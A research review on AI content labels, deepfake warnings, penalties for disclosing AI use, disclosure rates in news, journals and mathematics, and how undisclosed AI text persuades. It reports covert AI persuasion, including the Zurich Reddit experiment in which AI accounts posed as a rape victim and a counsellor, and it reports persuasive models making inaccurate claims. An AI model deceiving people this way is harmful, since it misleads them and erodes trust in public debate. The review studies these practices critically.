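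Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real recording. The specific warning removed more than 60% of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group, but the rest was still clearly measurable. Even people who said they believed the warning were influenced by the deepfake. The vague warning reduced the deepfake's effect about as much as the specific one, but it also made people doubt the real recording, as did a false claim that the real recording was a deepfake.

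The groups in this experiment had only 34 to 48 people each. Carter is also fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as a clue the story required them to use. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,250 British participants and a different story. All participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a local politician driving the car. A warning made people much less inclined to blame him, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video. The researchers expected the warning to work better when the witness had an Indian rather than a British accent, because of prejudice against foreign accents, but it didn't. Participants found the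 Indian-accented witness more believable.

The larger sample makes that result firmer, though the story was still invented. Viewers were also told only that the content was "likely to be false", so one who remained slightly suspicious of the politician wasn't ignoring the warning. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that fact-checks also did not fully repair the damage to real politicians' reputations in the experiment with the Pelosi deepfake.

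These experiments are the most direct test of the hope that labels restore the value of recordings as evidence. A warning on a fake restores much of that value. But vague or wrong warnings reduce the value of genuine recordings, which is the harm Rini feared from deepfakes themselves.

### Effects on content without a label

When some items carry labels, people may trust the unlabelled ones more. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, and it is the "binary signal" that Senator Becker worried about in California. The idea comes from a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, which tested fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in the study's first experiment, the warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unflagged headlines rose by about 0.011.

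The German experiment tested the effect directly with images. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labelled. Belief in labelled images fell by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearest for real photographs, where greater belief was justified. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

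Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images can also make people judge some claims less accurately. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge 24 news posts, which combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. With labels, people rejected slightly more of the false claims that had AI-generated images (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But they also believed more of the false claims that had human-made images, and fewer of the true claims that had AI-generated images.

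Taken together, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study's measure of this ability, on which zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that is a drop from about 59% to 58% correct. The change barely passed the usual statistical threshold, so it is safer to conclude that the labels brought no overall improvement. Three-quarters of the participants who had seen the labels still wanted them on social media.

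Viewers who have learned to watch for labels may take the lack of one as a sign that a claim is true, which would help an old riot photograph pass as new.

Incomplete labelling is normal on real platforms. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample of high-risk content.

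As a rough illustration using the German figures, suppose a feed contains 100 fake images and the platform labels 33. Belief falls by 0.09 for each labelled fake, a total of about 3.0, and rises by 0.019 for each of the other 67, a total of about 1.3. The labels still reduce belief in fakes overall, and would as long as the platform labelled more than about 17 of the 100. This calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see, and it gives every fake equal weight, however harmful.

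The effect may be weaker for text. Altay and Gilardi tested for it in their headline experiments and did not find it, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. But a study of Airbnb profiles by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that readers, too, judge by comparison. The study presented the same human-written profiles as written by a person or by AI, and the AI description lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of both, according to Mitrevska and colleagues.

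One possible remedy is to label genuine content as well. When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" marks to headlines that had passed a check, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared. YouTube tells viewers when metadata confirms that a camera captured a video, and the Authors Guild offers a similar mark for human-written books. Neither mark shows that the content is true, so both could mislead people who read them as proof of accuracy.

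### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged opinions

The British label made an article seem less accurate, but neither that label nor the American one changed opinions about policy.

The British and American experiments are compatible even if doubts about accuracy do reduce persuasion, partly because the doubts are so slight. Suppose a message persuades people in proportion to how accurate they think it is. The unlabelled American messages scored about 64 out of 100 for accuracy and raised support by 9.35 points. If a label lowered that accuracy score by four points, the same proportion as the British label did, the rise in support would shrink by about 0.6 points. That loss is well inside the American experiment's uncertainty interval, and detecting it reliably would take around 30,000 participants.

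They may not carry over fully. A reader can weigh an argument for paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical messages like theirs may be unusually resistant to distrust of their source. Opinions on basic income also depend on what people think about work and taxes, which a label at the foot of an article won't change.

A label that leaves persuasion unchanged hasn't necessarily failed. The American messages had been checked for errors, so it was sensible for readers to find them equally persuasive with or without a label. The same label would be inadequate if the messages were false, or if a campaign used thousands of them to imitate public opinion, but the American experiment tested neither case.

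Most of the experiments on pictures tested beliefs about facts rather than opinions. If viewers are asked whether a celebrity really waved a flag in a boxing ring, a label gives them a direct reason to change their answer, because the answer depends heavily on whether the picture is a photograph. A label on an article gives readers a much weaker reason, because the article's facts may be right whether a person or an AI wrote it.

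People share posts that are funny or shocking, or that they agree with, so they can share a picture without believing it. That may be why the AI label on images reduced belief but not willingness to share. On headlines, the label reduced both. The sharing results all come from surveys that asked people what they intended to do.

### Whether labels protect viewers more than readers

No published experiment appears to have tested the same label on the same message in both written and visual form. Wang and colleagues came closest, with a label that covered both an article and the picture inside it, but they point out that they can't separate the effect of labelling the article from the effect of labelling the picture.

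Such an experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could take the invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, show it as a deepfake to some people and as text to others, and label half of the copies in each format. They would compare how much the label reduced belief in the deepfake and in the text. The sample would have to be large, since labels have small effects and the difference between two small effects is likely to be smaller still.

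Until someone does this, the case rests on comparing separate studies. The German label lowered belief in AI images by about 9% of the scale, roughly twice the British label's effect on how accurate people thought an article was. But the German images mostly showed events that never happened, while the British article described a real policy trial, so people had more reason to change their minds about the images.

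Defenders of stricter rules on images want labels partly to correct the belief that a camera recorded the scene. The experiments support this reason for labelling pictures, although labels lower belief only somewhat.

Labels lowered belief in both false headlines and fake pictures. They also made people less willing to share headlines, but hardly affected the sharing of images. The finding that labels don't weaken persuasion comes from studies of text and chatbots, and no comparable experiment has shown that labels make pictures less persuasive. These results don't support the claim that labels protect people who view images but are useless to people who read text.

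Labelling only the picture can also affect whether people believe the words beside it. In the EU, the health agency has to label its image of a crowded clinic but not the flu advisory that its press officer checked. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study were less willing to believe true claims that appeared with a labelled AI image, so some people may doubt sound medical advice because its illustration is labelled. The agency could avoid this by using a real photograph, or a drawing that nobody would mistake for one.

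## Why people who use AI to write seldom say so

A label that makes readers doubt an article can also make them think less of its author. This loss of trust, when the work hasn't changed, is called the disclosure penalty, and it gives people who write with AI a reason not to disclose it. Almost none of those who use AI to write for newspapers and academic journals do, but mathematicians have recently begun to disclose AI use in large numbers.

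### What an admission costs

Much of the evidence comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

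Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, but trust still fell. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves. The drop was slightly smaller among people with a positive view of technology, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

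Their explanation is that people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, divides this into three objections. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT, and 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Asked to elaborate, they wrote that it wasn't common practice, that the acquaintance was taking the easy route, and that it seemed insincere. The researchers had defined each type of objection before asking for examples, so the answers illustrate the objections but don't show how common each one is.

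In a second study, disclosing AI use made a person's conduct seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and trust fell. If this account is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. The objection about effort could last longer, because using AI can still look lazy when everybody does it.

Trust in people fell further when a third party exposed their use of AI, for example with a detector, than when they disclosed it themselves.

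Graphic designers also faced this penalty, and Dibia describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they believed AI had made them. Illustrators and writers therefore have a similar motive for not saying that they used AI.

### Where the penalty is larger or smaller

A short notice may do a newspaper very little harm. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave people news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly reworked or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. In two later sessions, 16 people saw one-line notices, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". Another 18 saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

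| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Its effect on subscriptions was clear only when AI had written most of the article. Of the 34 participants, 22 said they preferred the detailed notice, even though it did the newspaper the most harm.

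The study was small, and everyone saw the articles without notices first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later scores. The one-line notice may also have been harmless because it was vague. One version said AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and a participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant. Prajod and colleagues also had to exclude six people who missed or ignored a notice.

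Disclosing AI use tends to harm readers' opinion of a writer more when the writing is personal. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts such as an encyclopedia entry, a campaign speech and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and rated the author again. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and interpersonal writing. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

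That result fits the reaction of the widower who feels cheated by a condolence letter written by a chatbot. But the participants learned about the AI only after they had formed an impression of the author, and they learned it from the researchers rather than the author. The experiment is therefore closer to a writer being caught using AI than to a writer disclosing it at the top of the page.

Researchers seem to mind AI editing much less. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. The participants rated summaries written by a person and revised by a language model highest, and those written entirely by the model lowest. They couldn't reliably tell which were which, but their guesses about authorship still affected their ratings. The model was a small one from 2024, so a current model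 might do better when writing alone.

The penalty also depends on what readers compare the text with. The Airbnb profiles lost trust only when readers saw a mix of human and AI ones, which Jakesch and colleagues named the "Replicant Effect" in 2019. This suggests that the first host to admit using AI loses trust, but that the loss might largely disappear if every host did the same, so each host is better off waiting for the others to admit it first.

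Some labels have produced no penalty. Joos and colleagues point out that Li and Yang, who found no effect from AI labels, ran a larger and more recent experiment than the Airbnb one. The penalty is common, but its size varies too much to give as a single figure.

### What silence gains

Writers who don't disclose that they used AI keep its benefits and avoid the penalty for admitting it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Each writer then received an AI-generated paragraph arguing the same position and could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They also saw the writers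 of those paragraphs as more confident and better educated.

In 63% of cases, the writers preferred the AI version to the one they had already written, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They had edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. People who feel that a model has written what they meant may see nothing to disclose, so some of those who don't mention AI probably aren't trying to hide it.

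### How often people disclose

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 online articles from 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing.

False alarms could explain only a small part of that total. Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news, while the economists Jabarian and Imas measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. If it wrongly flagged the study's human-written articles at that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. Some of Russell's colleagues on the study work for Pangram's maker, but a rival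 detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test sample.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. They found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers, so many of the writers may never have been told to disclose it. The detector also can't show what AI did in a mixed article. Some of the writers who didn't disclose AI use may have used it only to polish their prose, which few rules would require them to mention.

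Missing policies explain less of the nondisclosure in academic journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had rules on AI, nearly all of which required disclosure. It also searched the methods and acknowledgments sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The share was rising but had reached only 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025.

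He and Bu estimated actual AI use with a statistical method that gives the probable share of AI content in a large group of papers. It doesn't judge any single paper, so it has no false-alarm rate of the kind Pangram has. They checked the trend with three other methods, including a commercial detector. For early 2025, they estimated the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1.

That ratio is rough. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can look like AI writing, and the method can't distinguish drafting from polishing, which some journals don't ask authors to declare. The search would also have missed disclosures in cover letters or submission forms. But even a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean that most authors said nothing.

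The journals' rules seem to have made little difference. AI use grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed it appeared in journals with policies, about as many as expected by chance if 70% of journals have them. He and Bu didn't test any explanations, but they suggest that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure how much use they must disclose, or may fear that reviewers will doubt their originality.

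Novelists are no more open with their readers. Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. Books with a lot of detected AI text sold in commercial numbers and displaced other books from the top of the rankings, and none of their authors disclosed AI use to readers. Some may have told Amazon, which doesn't pass the information on to buyers.

### Why mathematicians disclose more

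In April 2026, 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using AI. By August, 25% did, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Six percent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked by hand all 152 new preprints in two fields during one week in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures, and six reported using no AI. The other 85 had no statement about AI use.

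| Writing | Sample | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 200 articles flagged by a detector | 3.5% |
| Journal articles, early 2025 | All papers in the sample | 0.43% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | All papers | 25% |
| Preprints in two mathematical fields, September 2026 | All papers | 40% |

The newspaper figure is a share of flagged articles, while the others are shares of all papers. If the detector flagged 9.1% of newspaper articles and 3.5% of those disclosed AI use, about 0.3% of all newspaper articles carried a disclosure. Mathematicians therefore disclosed AI use around a hundred times as often. The dates differ by a year or more, and part of the gap must come from greater use of AI in mathematics.

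Of the 61 papers in De Bie's count that reported AI use, 53 said it had helped with the mathematics. An author who credits a model with a lemma is describing a research method, and De Bie compares a good disclosure statement to a methods section. He considers mentioning language editing optional in many cases. The high disclosure rate in mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematicians readily admit to AI-written prose.

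Mathematicians probably also lose less trust than journalists when they disclose that they used AI. Other experts can check a proof line by line, so they don't have to rely on the author's word. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, wants reviewers to judge correctness by the same standard whether or not the author used AI. Newspaper readers can't check an interview this way, so if they suspect that AI wrote the article, they may wonder whether the interview took place.

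Mathematicians have also been putting pressure on one another. In June 2026 a group of them signed a declaration proposing rules on AI (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, *Scientific American*). For every paper he counted, De Bie emailed the authors and asked for a statement. He had received 33 replies when he wrote about the exercise, and several authors promised to add a statement. No study has separated the effect of this pressure from the other explanations.

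### When silence pays

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a writer 10 units of trust and that being found out costs 25. These numbers are invented, but the second is larger because exposure does more damage than confession. If p is the chance of discovery, silence costs 25p on average. It is cheaper than disclosure when

25p < 10, or p < 0.4.

A writer who cares only about trust should therefore keep quiet about using AI whenever the chance of being found out is below 40%. In general, the threshold is the trust lost by disclosing divided by the trust lost by being found out.

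For most single pieces of text, the chance is probably far below that. Readers do little better than guess at whether AI wrote a text, and even strong suspicion may do the writer little harm. Dibia found that half of the critical reviews of one Amazon bestseller complained of AI authorship, but the book still had an average rating of 4.1 stars.

Hiding AI use is riskier for someone who publishes often. Suppose a columnist has a 1% chance of being found out with each article, and a single discovery ruins the reputation of all of them. After 100 articles, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If admitting AI use would have meant a one-time loss of 10 units, the expected loss from silence exceeds it after about 50 articles. A guest who writes a single opinion piece takes a much smaller risk.

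Russell and colleagues' data on three national newspapers fit this reasoning. Most of the opinion writers whose work the detector flagged were occasional contributors, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged articles. But the data measure AI use, not whether writers disclosed it. Occasional contributors also get less help from editors, which may help explain the difference.

The calculation supports the objection that a duty to label AI text would mainly burden honest writers. If few people check, writers who obey lose 10 units, while those who ignore the rule lose almost nothing. Schilke and Reimann likewise warn that a penalty for disclosure encourages people to hide their use of AI and falls on those who comply.

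However, the experiments show only that writers have a motive not to disclose their use of AI. Writers who had stayed silent were not asked why, and at newspapers with no policy, the simplest explanation may be that nobody asked them to disclose it.

### Why discovery is likelier with images

An AI-generated picture often carries a marking in its file that can expose the use of AI even if nobody complains. If a platform's label did as much damage as any other exposure, the person posting the picture would be better off disclosing the use of AI at the 61% labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for marked test uploads, but better off saying nothing at the 33% rate for high-risk deepfakes.

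A realistic picture can also conflict with other evidence. If it shows a street on a particular day, people who were there may have their own photographs, and a neighbour may know that one of the buildings has no balcony. An AI-written column on tax policy doesn't depict a particular place and moment. Readers can find errors in it, but people make errors too, so the errors don't prove that AI wrote it.

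Readers more often identify AI-written text through the writer's carelessness, such as the chatbot responses that some of Dibia's reviewers said were left in a book. A careful writer would remove them. An accusation based on style is easy to deny, and a short post may contain too few words for a detector or a watermark to show whether AI wrote it.

The difference could shrink. Published articles stay online, where anyone can run newer detectors on them, and Russell and colleagues plan to update the public dashboard that shows their results. A writer who doesn't disclose AI use today could therefore be found out years later. Someone who makes pictures with a generator that adds no markings may also be as safe from discovery as a writer.

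### What would change the calculation

One way to encourage disclosure is to reduce the harm it does to the writer. If AI use became so ordinary that admitting it did 3 units of harm instead of 10, staying silent would benefit the writer only when the chance of discovery was below 12%. Schilke and Reimann recommend that workplaces treat AI use as normal and legitimate. Some newspapers may already lose little by disclosing AI use in routine reports. Advance Publications discloses it in its weather reports, and the detector found signs of AI in 81% of the publisher's weather articles.

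Guo's proposal for mathematics would go further by having evaluators give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would then gain nothing by passing off a model's routine calculation as their own. This could work for judging research, but it wouldn't suit a thank-you letter, whose value comes partly from the effort of writing it.

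Audits would raise the chance of discovery. If an editor's detector catches 90% of AI-written articles, the editor would have to check 44% of all articles to raise the chance of discovery to 40%. If the penalty for being caught were 100 units instead of 25, checking 11% would give the same expected penalty. A heavier penalty also makes a false accusation more serious, so editors would need to look at drafts and notes before acting on a detector's score.

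Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters keep a record of their AI use and that outside contributors state what they used when they submit an article. Writers who are asked can't excuse their silence by saying that nobody asked. Those who want to hide their AI use have to lie, and being caught in a lie would probably hurt them more than being found to have kept quiet.

Disclosures could also describe what the person did. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals should require detailed statements, and he begins with his own. He used a model to find examples and legal precedents, to find words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography, but he wrote all the text himself. De Bie wants authors to say which section or theorem AI helped with, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. A local newspaper could write, "Our reporter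 attended the meeting and interviewed two councillors. AI drafted this article from her notes."

The evidence that this would reduce the penalty is weak so far. Trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people said that a human had reviewed the work, and Prajod and colleagues' detailed notice mentioned human review too. But "reviewed by a human" is vague and anyone can say it, whereas readers can check whether a named reporter was at a particular meeting. Prajod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which listing an article's sources reduced the penalty. Many of their own participants wanted a short notice with a link to the details, which might satisfy curious readers without putting off the rest.

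De Bie also asks mathematicians who used no AI to say so. Six of the 152 papers include such a statement. If most papers written without AI included one, a paper with no statement about AI use would stand out, and readers could reasonably ask its authors why.

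## What undisclosed AI text does to what people believe

Readers usually assume a person wrote AI-written text unless they are told otherwise. The text can change their minds even when they know its source, so the harm done by concealment is only the difference between what they believe without a disclosure and what they would have believed with one. If an unlabelled article moves opinion by eight points and a labelled copy moves it by seven, concealment accounts for one point. Researchers have run many experiments on the effects of AI text, but few have compared the same text with and without disclosure.

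### How much AI text persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A model told simply to be persuasive shifted their agreement by 8.3 points more than in a control group, and one told to offer facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

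Undisclosed AI text is more often an article, a post or a review than a debate. Participants who only read a 200-word message moved by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for those who had a conversation. A smaller study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. People therefore don't have to talk to a chatbot for its arguments to affect them. A month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

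The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about seven times as many false claims, but also about three times as many true ones.

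Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the experiments, gave a simpler explanation for the inaccurate claims, saying that a chatbot that has to produce a huge number of facts will at some point "run out of good ones".

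Rand also worked with Hause Lin and colleagues on experiments with voters, which *Nature* published in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News reports that about six minutes of conversation moved people between two and four points out of 100 towards the candidate they opposed. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. The American shifts had shrunk a month later but were still measurable. They seldom changed how people planned to vote.

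According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so none of its effects on them depended on concealment.

A more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing undisclosed AI, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

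The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An AI that posts short comments under a false name may be no more persuasive than a skilled person, though it would be much cheaper. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

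Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem even if most claims are true, because people who can't tell good information from bad depend on whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions. But all the participants were equally uninformed about the AI, so the experiment can't show whether a notice would have made them more careful.

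### What concealment adds to persuasion

Most experiments that varied only whether people were told about the AI have found that hiding it adds little to persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made almost no difference to how persuasive policy messages were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which an AI persuaded people about equally well whether they thought they were talking to a human or a machine. However, in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies released up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues mention one in which an AI label made political arguments less persuasive.

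Persuasion that survives a label isn't caused by concealment. This weakens the argument that AI text needs labels because it is so persuasive.

Hiding the purpose of a message can matter much more than hiding that AI wrote it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot's effect fell by about half when people could read its instructions. Those people also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, so a campaign has good reason to keep its instructions secret.

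However, a persuader who hides their purpose has to hold back. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, a randomly chosen group got a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this version had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

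Only 60% of the group meant to receive the hidden arguments had even one conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This doesn't fully explain the small overall effect, because the estimated effect on the people the arguments did reach was still only 0.068. The sentences about basic income totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt.

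Even with this restrained approach, the people whose chatbot had a secret purpose were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues knew that they were talking to a chatbot and might meet persuasive material, but not what the chatbot was meant to do. The result is good evidence that a company would struggle to secretly steer its users by changing its chatbot's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about AI accounts that pretend to be people, which can join only the conversations that suit them.

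### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone there. They used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the project, describes how the comments were produced. Software assigned each suitable post to one of three kinds of reply. For a personalised reply, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then wrote 16 drafts, used another model to pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each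 comment for harmful content.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, using the poster's guessed characteristics | 18% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

These figures probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The researchers assigned posts at random to the three kinds of AI reply, but people choose where to comment and may write their replies quickly. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. A delta shows that a poster found an argument good enough to acknowledge, but nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted. The researchers have since withdrawn the results from publication.

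The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Nobody had asked the forum's users for consent, and its rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were debating people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

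The researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university, whose ethics committee had approved the project, at first said the risks were minimal and the insights important, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit considered legal action. The researchers then apologised, promised not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

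On r/ChangeMyView, the AI could take part in the debate only because its use was concealed. An honest label would have shown that the comment broke the rules, and the moderators could have removed it before the poster replied. Label experiments don't capture this effect because they show people the labelled message and test whether it still persuades them.

It also claimed experiences it couldn't have had. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity. That category includes nationality and occupation, so most of these claims may have been much milder than posing as a rape victim. Still, someone who changes her mind because she thinks a trauma counsellor disagrees with her has been misled, even if every general statement in the comment is true. This is very close to the case of the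 invented witness on the collapsing bridge.

The experiment can't show how much these personas helped, because it had no honest version for comparison and the public data don't record which model or method produced each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI relied more on outside sources, and less on personal experience, than human commenters did. The AI may have succeeded more because of well-organised information than because of invented lives.

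According to the team's summary, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, though the order of events is unclear. Unlike readers, who saw one comment at a time, Reddit could look at how an account behaved.

### False impressions of the writer

AI can also mislead readers about a real person who signs the text. Röttger and colleagues had readers rate people's own paragraphs and their AI-assisted ones on 29 qualities, from confidence to the writer's likely income, and all 29 ratings shifted. With AI assistance, the writers seemed clearer, better informed and slightly less angry. On a 100-point scale, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. Readers were much more likely to take them for native English speakers.

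The changes were biggest when the model had only a rating or a few notes to work from, and about half as big when it rewrote a complete paragraph. Someone who asks a chatbot only to rephrase her opinion may therefore still give readers a different idea of who she is and how strongly she feels.

The study compared the AI version with the impression that people's own writing gave, which can itself be wrong. Someone with dyslexia may seem less educated in her own prose than she is, and AI help could correct that. The shift towards extreme opinions is harder to defend. Most writers said they didn't want it, but warning them about it didn't make them edit more or like the AI version less. The researchers more than halved this shift by having software choose the draft closest to the writer's own position. Writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases instead of 59%, so an AI company has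 little commercial reason to do the same.

These impressions affected what readers did. In a trust game with real money, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to send to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They sent about 1.6 pence more to people whose paragraphs were AI-assisted. In another test, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than human-written ones. This advantage rose to 2.9 points where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and disappeared where it had barely changed that impression.

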